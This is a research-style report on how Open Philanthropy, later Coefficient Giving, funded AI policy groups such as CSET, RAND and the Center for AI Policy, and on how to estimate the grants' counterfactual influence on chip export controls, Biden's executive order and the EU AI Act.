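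## Which AI policy groups were funded and which were passed over

The Future of Life Institute could lobby openly in Brussels because Vitalik Buterin's gift had made it independent of other donors. Few of the American groups that worried about catastrophic risk were as independent, so Open Philanthropy largely decided which of them could grow. It gave CSET more than $100 million and RAND at least $37 million, and started the Horizon fellowship. It declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict safety laws and closed in 2025.

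### The smaller grants

The table lists some of the many other think tanks and research groups where Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy work. The Carnegie figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research*, the Safe AI Forum and Forecasting Research Institute figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses*, and the Epoch AI figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

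| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | UCLA law school | $1.5m | AI governance work | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017–18 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $660,352 | Richard Danzig's report and talks to officials | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | CNAS | $101,187 | Meetings of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | CNAS | $24,350 | Planning of possible AI governance projects | Open Philanthropy |
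| After January 2020 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 | AI safety standards | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 or earlier | Rethink Priorities | $612,185 | AI governance research | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | $597,717 over two years | Research on international AI governance | Longterm Wiki |
| Undated | Forecasting Research Institute | $358,850 | Forecasts of when AI will reach set danger levels | Open Philanthropy |
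| Undated | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | AI policy work | Open Philanthropy |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | $68m over three years | Public data on AI progress | Coefficient Giving |

The entries before Epoch's add up to about $5.3 million, roughly a twentieth of CSET's AI grants. The real total was higher because these entries leave out some grants. For example, Open Philanthropy also funded CNAS research on ways to enforce rules through the chips themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

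Open Philanthropy's short notices of these grants don't give the recipients' budgets, but some recipients must have depended on its money much more than others. Carnegie, a large institution with many donors, could have managed without $300,000 a year. Rethink Priorities is a research group that grew out of the EA movement, and its AI governance team later became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Open Philanthropy funded the group and also hoped to use the group's research in its own grantmaking.

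### The funder's rules

In his 2020 post, Muehlhauser responded to uncertainty about whether policies would do good or harm by favouring four kinds of work: research into which policy goals would help, research and advocacy for goals the funder had already accepted, recruitment and training for the field, and better advice for governments and companies. He had no concrete list of accepted goals because his team's views were still changing. A group campaigning for a particular law had to persuade the funder both that the law was good and that the group was competent, while a think tank only had to persuade the funder of its competence.

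In its later *Request for proposals* for AI governance work, Open Philanthropy also looked for a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, a good track record, sound judgement and awareness of what could go wrong. It usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year, favoured research at established institutions and discouraged new organisations with broad aims. The six subjects it listed included developing policy proposals in enough detail for officials to debate, but not lobbying or public campaigning.

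Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), described the approach again in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in November 2024. His team spent almost no time advocating policies itself and funded many groups that often disagreed, sometimes recommending opposite policies. Most of the money went to training people and to basic research. He also thought AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed substantial regulation.

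By 2025 the funder was more willing to say which policies it liked. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments should already be using many of their powers to reduce catastrophic risks. They cited California's SB 53 and a bipartisan Senate bill as valuable proposals, but were sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. They also thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. Once the funder had formed views on some policies, uncertainty about whether a policy would do good or harm became a weaker reason to leave lobbying to others.

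### The Center for AI Policy

The Center began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It registered as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that no other group he knew of combined this status with a focus on Congress, public advocacy for mandatory safety rules and a grassroots network.

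The Center's main product was a model law, published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to hire private auditors, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. Companies would share liability for catastrophes, and wholesalers would report large sales of AI chips. The Center wanted the government to be able to order a pause in AI development, though it did not ask for one.

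In under two years the Center's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted significant changes to their draft bills, according to Green-Lowe, who did not name them because that would have broken Washington's norms. None of the bills passed. The Center was also the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought it absurd that nobody else had supported such an uncontroversial measure, and he had a point, since many better-funded groups worried about this risk.

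In 2024 donors wrote the Center for AI Policy six-figure cheques after half-hour calls, but the next year its funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left when Green-Lowe appealed for help in May 2025. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had refused to fund it. They told him that they had better options, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that they had heard unfavourable opinions from third parties. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the Center's closure that June, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. The Center finished estimating the cost of its model law in its last normal week, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

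The Center's budget was within Open Philanthropy's usual range for a first grant, so its size was not the problem. The law may have been an obstacle, because the Center was not a charity and private foundations face legal limits on paying for lobbying, though wealthy donors can give their own money. Much of the founding team also left soon after the Center hired its first professionals, and it did not have a full staff until January 2025. A funder could reasonably have approved of lobbying and still doubted this group. Open Philanthropy did support Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group with a broader agenda. Muehlhauser warned in 2024 that most guesses about why his team refused a grant were wrong, but the team did not explain its refusals, so people could only guess.

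Groups that wanted to stop or slow AI development had fewer potential funders. The most sympathetic large donor was Jaan Tallinn, whose money had also supported the Center. His priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving.

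### Advice from inside or pressure from outside

In another post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk from AI, and encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue their case loudly. But he thought argument could achieve only so much while AI had caused few deaths and automated little of the economy. Most of the concrete progress he cited, including the network of AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice and the chip export controls, came from dozens of people who had worked for years mostly out of sight. Such people need officials to trust them, and a clumsy campaign can damage that trust or turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

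Green-Lowe's best argument was that laws last longer than executive orders. Trump had easily cancelled Biden's executive order, whereas Congress rarely repeals its own laws. To get a law passed, advocates have to say plainly what they want and whom they represent, because members of Congress care whether a bill is popular as well as whether it is wise. Many of the staff he met had never heard that AI could be catastrophic. He expected the best chance of a strong law to come after a disaster, as the Patriot Act did after the attacks of September 2001, and wanted Congress to know the Center by then. A commenter on his appeal added that people who gain access by keeping quiet may be ignored when they finally speak.

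The EU's code of practice, one of Muehlhauser's examples, supports both his view and Green-Lowe's. Experts drafted it largely out of public view, but they did so only because the AI Act required a code, and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied publicly for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Green-Lowe's approach produced fewer visible results. Still, two years is a short trial for a strategy that depends on being ready for a crisis, and it cost little. Anthropic's gift to Public First, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), would have covered the Center's minimum budget for more than 12 years.

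### What dependence on one donor did

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of AI safety philanthropy and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some of that research.

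It also estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least promising AI safety grants Good Ventures was making. The estimate may be generous, because it was trying to attract those donors. If the estimate is roughly right, some of the field's best opportunities lacked money partly because they did not suit the couple who fund Good Ventures.

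Conservative groups were the clearest case of groups being passed over. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In the 2024 lukeprog thread, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this strongly discouraged people from starting such groups. Muehlhauser replied that other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Both could be right, since few people will start an organisation they expect the largest donor to refuse to fund. The shortage of conservative groups mattered more after Republicans took control of the White House and Congress in January 2025.

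Having one main donor also let opponents concentrate their attacks on that donor. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought press stories linking advocacy groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but did not know whether this had affected the Center. Another commenter suspected that funders with stakes in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident of it and pointed out that Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic and still funded the Center.

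The evidence of self-censorship is thin. Habryka's best guess was that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures. Muehlhauser had already written, in the post that opened the thread, that his team had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points. He later added a list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, then had to correct it because it included two journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest of the list shows that grantees felt free to criticise OpenAI or Anthropic, but Habryka was worried about criticism of the donor. Habryka's own career is mild evidence against his guess, because Moskovitz was among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking fund Habryka announced in 2026.

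Some groups probably missed out because there were too few grantmakers to assess their proposals. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work full-time. During his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausible proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026, partly so that staff could spend more time seeking out projects themselves. That may have produced better grants, but it made funding harder to get for applicants the staff did not already know.

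### Whether new donors had changed this by late 2026

Coefficient Giving's share of the funding was falling even as its own giving grew. The *AI safety funder bulletin* attributes $400 million to it in 2025, almost three-quarters of the total for all listed funders. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, or about 56%. Many of these figures are guesses, some money appears twice, and they include technical research as well as policy. Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million in 2025, which would make its share that year about 70%.

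Coefficient Giving was also relying less on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all its causes. Habryka had guessed the year before that about 95% of the giving it influenced came from Good Ventures, though he said the share might be much lower in AI policy.

The largest new sums were likely to come from AI companies and their staff. The bulletin forecasts $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic went public that autumn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also planned to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Olson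 (2026) had predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two companies' share sales would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Little of this money had arrived by the end of November. The founders' promise is not legally binding, as Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reported from the company's filings. Many employees could not sell or donate most of their shares until the following spring. Some already had cash because Anthropic had let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares from February, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

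More donors will not necessarily mean more independent decisions. América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* singled out Coefficient Giving as well placed to channel the new donations, and Coefficient Giving already employed about two-thirds of the staff in the bulletin's list. A group that wants to slow Anthropic down may also find Anthropic's shareholders no easier to persuade than Good Ventures. But those shareholders don't all think alike. Jacob Coxon, one of the current and former employees who have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity, left the company and warned that superintelligence could escape human control.

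## How much policy change can be credited to the grants

People who became rich from AI in 2026 could read long lists of policies that Open Philanthropy's grantees had worked on, but very few estimates of the grants' counterfactual impact. This is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. It is usually much smaller than the policy's effect, because other people would have done some of the same work.

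### How to estimate what a grant changed

An estimate for a think tank or fellowship has to answer five questions:

1. Would the organisation have existed without the grant?
2. Would its people have reached their government posts anyway?
3. Would the government have adopted the policy anyway, perhaps later or in another form?
4. Did the policy reduce the risk of a catastrophe?
5. Did the policy last?

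The questions about the organisation, its people and the adoption of the policy can each be answered with a probability. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that the grant made the difference.

Suppose a think tank's former staff helped write an export rule. The numbers that follow are only illustrative. A sceptic might see an 80% chance that nobody else would have paid for a similar think tank. Without it, there might have been a 40% chance that its staff would have missed their government posts, since several already had senior careers. If they had missed them, there might have been a 30% chance that the government would not have adopted a similar rule. The sceptic's answer is

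0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10.

An admirer might choose 95%, 70% and 60%, which gives

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.40.

Both sets of numbers are defensible, and each of the admirer's is at most double the sceptic's, but the resulting answers differ fourfold, even without considering whether the rule was good. If the think tank cost $55 million, the donor paid the equivalent of $550 million for one such rule by the sceptic's estimate and about $138 million by the admirer's.

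The calculation counts only influence through people's careers. Officials might also have used the think tank's papers without hiring its staff, and including that influence would raise the estimate. The calculation also doesn't account for what the staff would have done otherwise. Matheny had directed IARPA before CSET existed and might have influenced chip policy from another government job.

If a grant led the government to adopt a rule two years earlier than it otherwise would have, the grant deserves credit only for those two years of the rule. People who expect AI to advance quickly may still value those two years highly.

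Counterfactual credit for a policy can add up to more than 100%. The chip controls probably needed both Jake Sullivan's support and officials who could tell him which chips mattered. If so, each had a counterfactual impact equal to the whole policy, because losing either one would have made the plan fail. A donor can reasonably use that figure when deciding on a grant, but nobody can add it to the figures that other donors, commissions and officials might claim.

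### Checking the story against documents and dates

Political scientists test claims like these by process tracing. They split a causal story into steps, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it in documents, dates and interviews. They do the same for rival explanations. Some tests can only rule a story out. For example, a memo written after officials finished a rule cannot have influenced it. Other evidence comes close to proof, such as a draft from outside government whose unusual wording appears in the final text. Most evidence is weaker, and its value depends on how much more likely it would be if the story were true than if it were false.

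The careers of CSET's alumni show why this matters. Imagine someone who starts with a 50% belief that CSET changed the chip controls. If it did, former CSET staff would very probably have been working in the White House, say with 90% probability. But if CSET had merely hired people who were already on their way there, the probability might still be 60%. Learning about their jobs should therefore raise the belief only to

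(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Testimony from a rival can be stronger evidence. Suppose there was a 60% chance that someone like Gregory Allen of CSIS would credit CSET if it had mattered, and a 20% chance if it had not. His crediting CSET would raise the probability that it mattered from 60% to about 82%. These inputs are also guesses, but the comparison shows why a long list of former employees is weaker evidence than it looks.

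The chip controls are the best documented of the seven cases. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* drew on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Alan Estevez, who took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in spring 2022, recalled a breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny told him that they were planning something big and would need his help. The plan therefore came to Commerce from the White House. Estevez also remembered that the White House wanted to restrict more items than his department did. Without Chhabra's team, the 2022 rule would most likely have been narrower.

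Concern about transformative AI probably helped motivate at least some of the officials behind the rule, although a commenter on the EA Forum thought this very unlikely soon after it came out. In the same interviews, some former officials told WIRED that artificial general intelligence had been explicitly on their minds, while others mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons or China's hypersonic missiles. They were speaking in 2025, when powerful AI seemed much less fanciful, and this may have affected their memories.

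Rival explanations also pass several tests. According to The Wire China, both parties in Congress cheered the controls and Republicans wanted more, so a tough policy carried little political risk, whoever proposed it. Transformer describes how the defence software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI used the threat from China to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget while winning large defence contracts. Their campaign helps explain the mood in Washington, but much less about why officials restricted chips by speed and link bandwidth, the kind of detail CSET's alumni had studied.

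Biden's executive order presents a different problem, because many articles about RAND's role in it rely on a single Politico investigation. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) called that role critical, but it was repeating Politico's reporting and isn't independent evidence. If someone published the drafts that RAND staff reportedly gave officials, readers could quickly compare them with section 4 of the order.

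### The cases compared

In the table, "strong" means documents or several insiders show how the grants changed the result. "Moderate" means the people, dates and some testimony fit, but a serious alternative explanation remains. "Weak" means the evidence shows little more than access or similar ideas.

| Case | Likely result without the grants | Best evidence of influence | Grade | Position in late 2026 |
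|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's founding | A smaller or later centre, or none | The $55 million launch grant | Strong | Open, with less certain funding |
| National AI commission | Same chair and same focus on China | Five CSET papers in one chapter's notes | Moderate for details, weak for direction | Finished in 2021; Congress adopted some proposals |
| Chip export controls | Equipment controls, with a later or narrower rule on chips | Officials' interviews and a rival think tank's account | Moderate | Equipment controls remain; some chip sales allowed |
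| Executive Order 14110 | An order on powerful models with different details | Reported drafts by RAND staff | Moderate for section 4, weak for the order as a whole | Revoked; some state laws use its threshold |
| Fellowships | Fewer technical staff, with some fellows in similar jobs | Published placements and later job offers | Strong for staffing, weak for laws | Still recruiting |
| UK AI Safety Institute | A government AI body with less expertise on loss of control | Partners and staff from EA-funded groups | Moderate for its research, weak for its creation | Larger, with a new name and narrower remit |
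| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models, perhaps lighter | Published amendments that partly match the law | Weak to moderate | In force; high-risk rules postponed |

The evidence for the grants' influence is strongest for organisations and jobs, and weakens for outcomes closer to the text of a law. This is partly because grants are public and conversations with officials usually are not, so weak evidence does not prove that the influence was small. In the European case the lobbying was public, but several groups had asked for much the same thing. Even if the Future of Life Institute had won every amendment, most of the credit would belong to Vitalik Buterin's money rather than Open Philanthropy's.

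The cases are also not independent of one another, because Matheny founded CSET, sat on the commission, helped plan the chip controls and then ran RAND. If he would have been just as influential without Open Philanthropy, the grants deserve less credit in all these cases, but if the CSET grant made his later career possible, they deserve more in most of them. The exception is the commission, which he joined before the grant.

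### What evaluators have published

Outsiders have published little about whether this work succeeded. The EA Forum entry on CSET lists four reviews: a recommendation by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, a post by Nuño Sempere, and two annual comparisons of AI charities by a writer called Larks. All four predate the chip controls, so none covers the policy CSET is now best known for.

Founders Pledge gave Matheny's abilities as its main reason for recommending CSET, a reason that no longer applied after he left in 2021. Its recommendation also relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff. Founders Pledge did not know how much of CSET's funding gap would be filled in the following year. This matters to small donors because if a larger donor would have funded CSET anyway, their gifts mostly save that donor money.

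In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) found the congressional testimony that CSET listed thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had affected policy. It was also difficult to decide which testimony to count, because one witness had described himself as working for OpenAI and another had given his affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sempere left open whether CSET would do more to fight arms races or to amplify them. He made no numerical estimate and warned readers not to rely on his reviews for real decisions, because he had found significant errors in at least three of ten evaluations in an earlier post.

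In the end he expected CSET to be valuable because Open Philanthropy was still funding it. Otherwise, he would have been fairly uncertain whether it was a comparatively good bet. Founders Pledge had also deferred to Open Philanthropy, and Murdick later cited Open Philanthropy's second large grant as validation, so all three endorsements rest mostly on Open Philanthropy's judgment.

Sempere suggested looking back after Biden's first term to see how many of CSET's recommendations the administration had carried out. The results on three of CSET's main subjects are mixed. Biden's officials adopted the equipment controls and went well beyond CSET's advice on AI chips, while Congress dropped the easier immigration rules for scientists. A complete count would take little work, but it would only measure how closely policy matched CSET's recommendations. Establishing the cause would still require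 process tracing.

Reviews are scarce partly because few people want to pay for them. A commenter in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, an EA Forum discussion, added that candid evaluation is lacking because people in the field are fairly friendly with one another. The commenter also thought that many opinions about particular projects were intuitive and somewhat arbitrary. An evaluator would have trouble comparing a think tank with a fellowship when experts disagree about what makes AI dangerous.

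Open Philanthropy claims fairly modest credit in its own reviews. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Berger (2024), called its part in the year's major developments "sometimes modest". He wrote that grantees had contributed to the British summit and to Biden's order, and that without Open Philanthropy's early work "policymakers would have been slower to act". This is plausible in Britain, where the government had only months to find people who could test advanced models. But Berger did not say how much slower they would have been, or which parts of a policy would have been missing.

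In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that policymakers were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. He mentioned the California veto and the Senate's AI forums, which had led to little. His account is useful because a funder has no reason to invent setbacks. It also suggests that the momentum of 2023 depended more on ChatGPT than on the grants, since the momentum faded while the grantees were still active and funded.

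Berger and Oehlsen said they test different theories of how to reduce risk and adapt to what they learn. If the funder published its staff's forecasts for AI policy grants alongside the outcomes, others could judge whether it was learning.

The most detailed hostile account comes from Jacob Davis, who wrote the two Jacobin articles on CSET. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), he credited a network around CSET with shaping the chip controls and argued that the controls backfired. He thought Buchanan and his colleagues put too much faith in computing power, and that the controls led to DeepSeek's success by pushing Chinese companies to find more efficient algorithms.

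His evidence for influence is mostly careers and publications, which would look similar if CSET had hired people who already held these views. His case for harm depends on the controls having caused DeepSeek's efficiency, and his evidence for that is what he calls a broad suspicion among onlookers. Every AI company wants cheaper training, including those with unrestricted access to chips. The controls may well have made DeepSeek try harder, but nobody has shown how much.

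Davis is more persuasive about accountability. When DeepSeek released its model, investors who had bet on chips lost money within days. The advisers who had based public policy on a similar bet suffered no comparable loss, and several kept their government jobs. Davis also acknowledged that the CSET analyst Jack Corrigan had warned in December 2024 against concentrating on systems that need enormous computing power. He dismissed the warning as hedging, but it makes CSET harder to treat as a faction with a single plan.

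### Why admirers and critics both exaggerate

Grantees and donors have obvious reasons to claim a large influence on policy. CSET has to persuade donors that its research matters. In October 2025 the funder now called Coefficient Giving was urging other philanthropists to help fund a field it described as profoundly underfunded, and a record of success would help to persuade them. Former officials may like to be remembered for a historic policy. Effective altruists who gave up better-paid work for a job in Washington would like to think that their choice made a difference.

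Critics also have a reason to present the grants' influence as large, because exposing a donor matters little if the donor changed nothing. The more control over chip policy Davis attributes to CSET, the more he can blame it for the policy's costs. Companies that oppose AI rules benefit if voters believe one billionaire's network wrote those rules. Journalists can tell a clearer story about a small network than about a policy with several causes.

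These incentives change when influence becomes embarrassing. In his 2024 review, Berger took some credit for the previous year's policies, then responded to the charge of undue influence by stressing that the grantees disagreed deeply with one another. Both statements can be true, but he used the first to show impact and the second to answer criticism. RAND likewise described its part in Biden's order as smaller than Politico had reported.

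### When a policy does harm

A grant that influences policy can make the world more dangerous. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether an effect will be good or bad. Hits-based giving can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but far fewer that do harm, because each harmful grant cancels out a success of the same size.

The earlier estimates of influence look different once harm is possible. Suppose the admirer, who gave the grant 0.40 of the credit for the export rule, sees a 60% chance that the rule reduced risk and a 40% chance that it increased risk by the same amount. The grant is then worth

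0.40 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08

of a fully successful policy. The sceptic, who gave it only 0.10 of the credit but is 90% sure that the rule helped, gets 0.10 × (0.9 − 0.1), which is also 0.08. If the admirer's odds were reversed, so that harm was the likelier result, the answer would be −0.08, and more influence would mean more damage.

In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, written a week after the rule came out, Stephen Clare (as poppinfresh, 2022) considered whether the chip controls would help or harm. He thought less trade in an important technology might make war more likely because each side would have less to lose, though he found the evidence that trade promotes peace surprisingly mixed. But the controls might make war less likely if they delayed the moment when one power overtakes another and that moment is especially dangerous. He also worried about cooperation on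 climate change and pandemics. He did not know how these effects would balance, and thought that if the controls made conflict more likely, their net effect on existential risk was unclear.

Members of the movement who replied also disagreed about whether the controls, the largest decision about AI so far, had made people safer, even though the movement had spent years preparing for such decisions. One commenter thought the controls would slow Chinese AI by a few years, but that the United States would lose influence it could have used to press China on safety. Another expected them to convince China that it was in an arms race and should invest more.

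Later work has not settled this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, through which America and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It examines whether today's controls are as powerful as their advocates claim, and whether the debate has ignored some of their costs. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations, influenced by a supposed arms race, have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones and so made it easier for the military to adopt unreliable AI. CSET's early safety briefs are evidence that this is not true of every grantee. If it is true of others, comparing particular laws would not reveal the damage.

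### How to score a policy that did not last

A reversed policy deserves credit for what it achieved while it was in force and for any good effects that remained afterwards, minus any lasting costs. Biden's executive order lasted for just under 15 months. Suppose its reporting rules were worth 8 units of benefit a year and would have lasted eight years, for a total of 64. In 15 months they produced about 10. If state laws with the same threshold preserved a quarter of the annual benefit for the remaining 6.75 years, they would add another 13.5:

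(8 × 1.25) + (0.25 × 8 × 6.75) = 23.5.

On these invented numbers, the order achieved a little over a third of what its supporters had hoped for, and more than half of that came after Trump revoked it. The gains after the revocation count only if the states would not have written similar laws anyway. Any backlash the order caused among Republicans would reduce the total.

The harms of the chip controls may outlast the benefits. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) quotes a warning from December 2024 that Trump could cancel the controls without Congress and would probably face little public protest. He has not cancelled them all, but Phenomenal World (2025) reports that personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive was enough to make him drop the ban on the H20. Resuming sales cannot give Chinese developers back the years in which they had fewer good chips, nor can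 it undo Huawei's growth or the distrust between the two governments. A temporary control could therefore do more harm than either a lasting one or none at all, unless people used the extra time well.

A grant can be sensible even if it turns out badly, provided the funder judged the risk of failure realistically. Executive action was often the only option available, and it was always easy to reverse. Nobody in 2023 knew who would win the next election, but the next president's power to revoke the executive order was well known.
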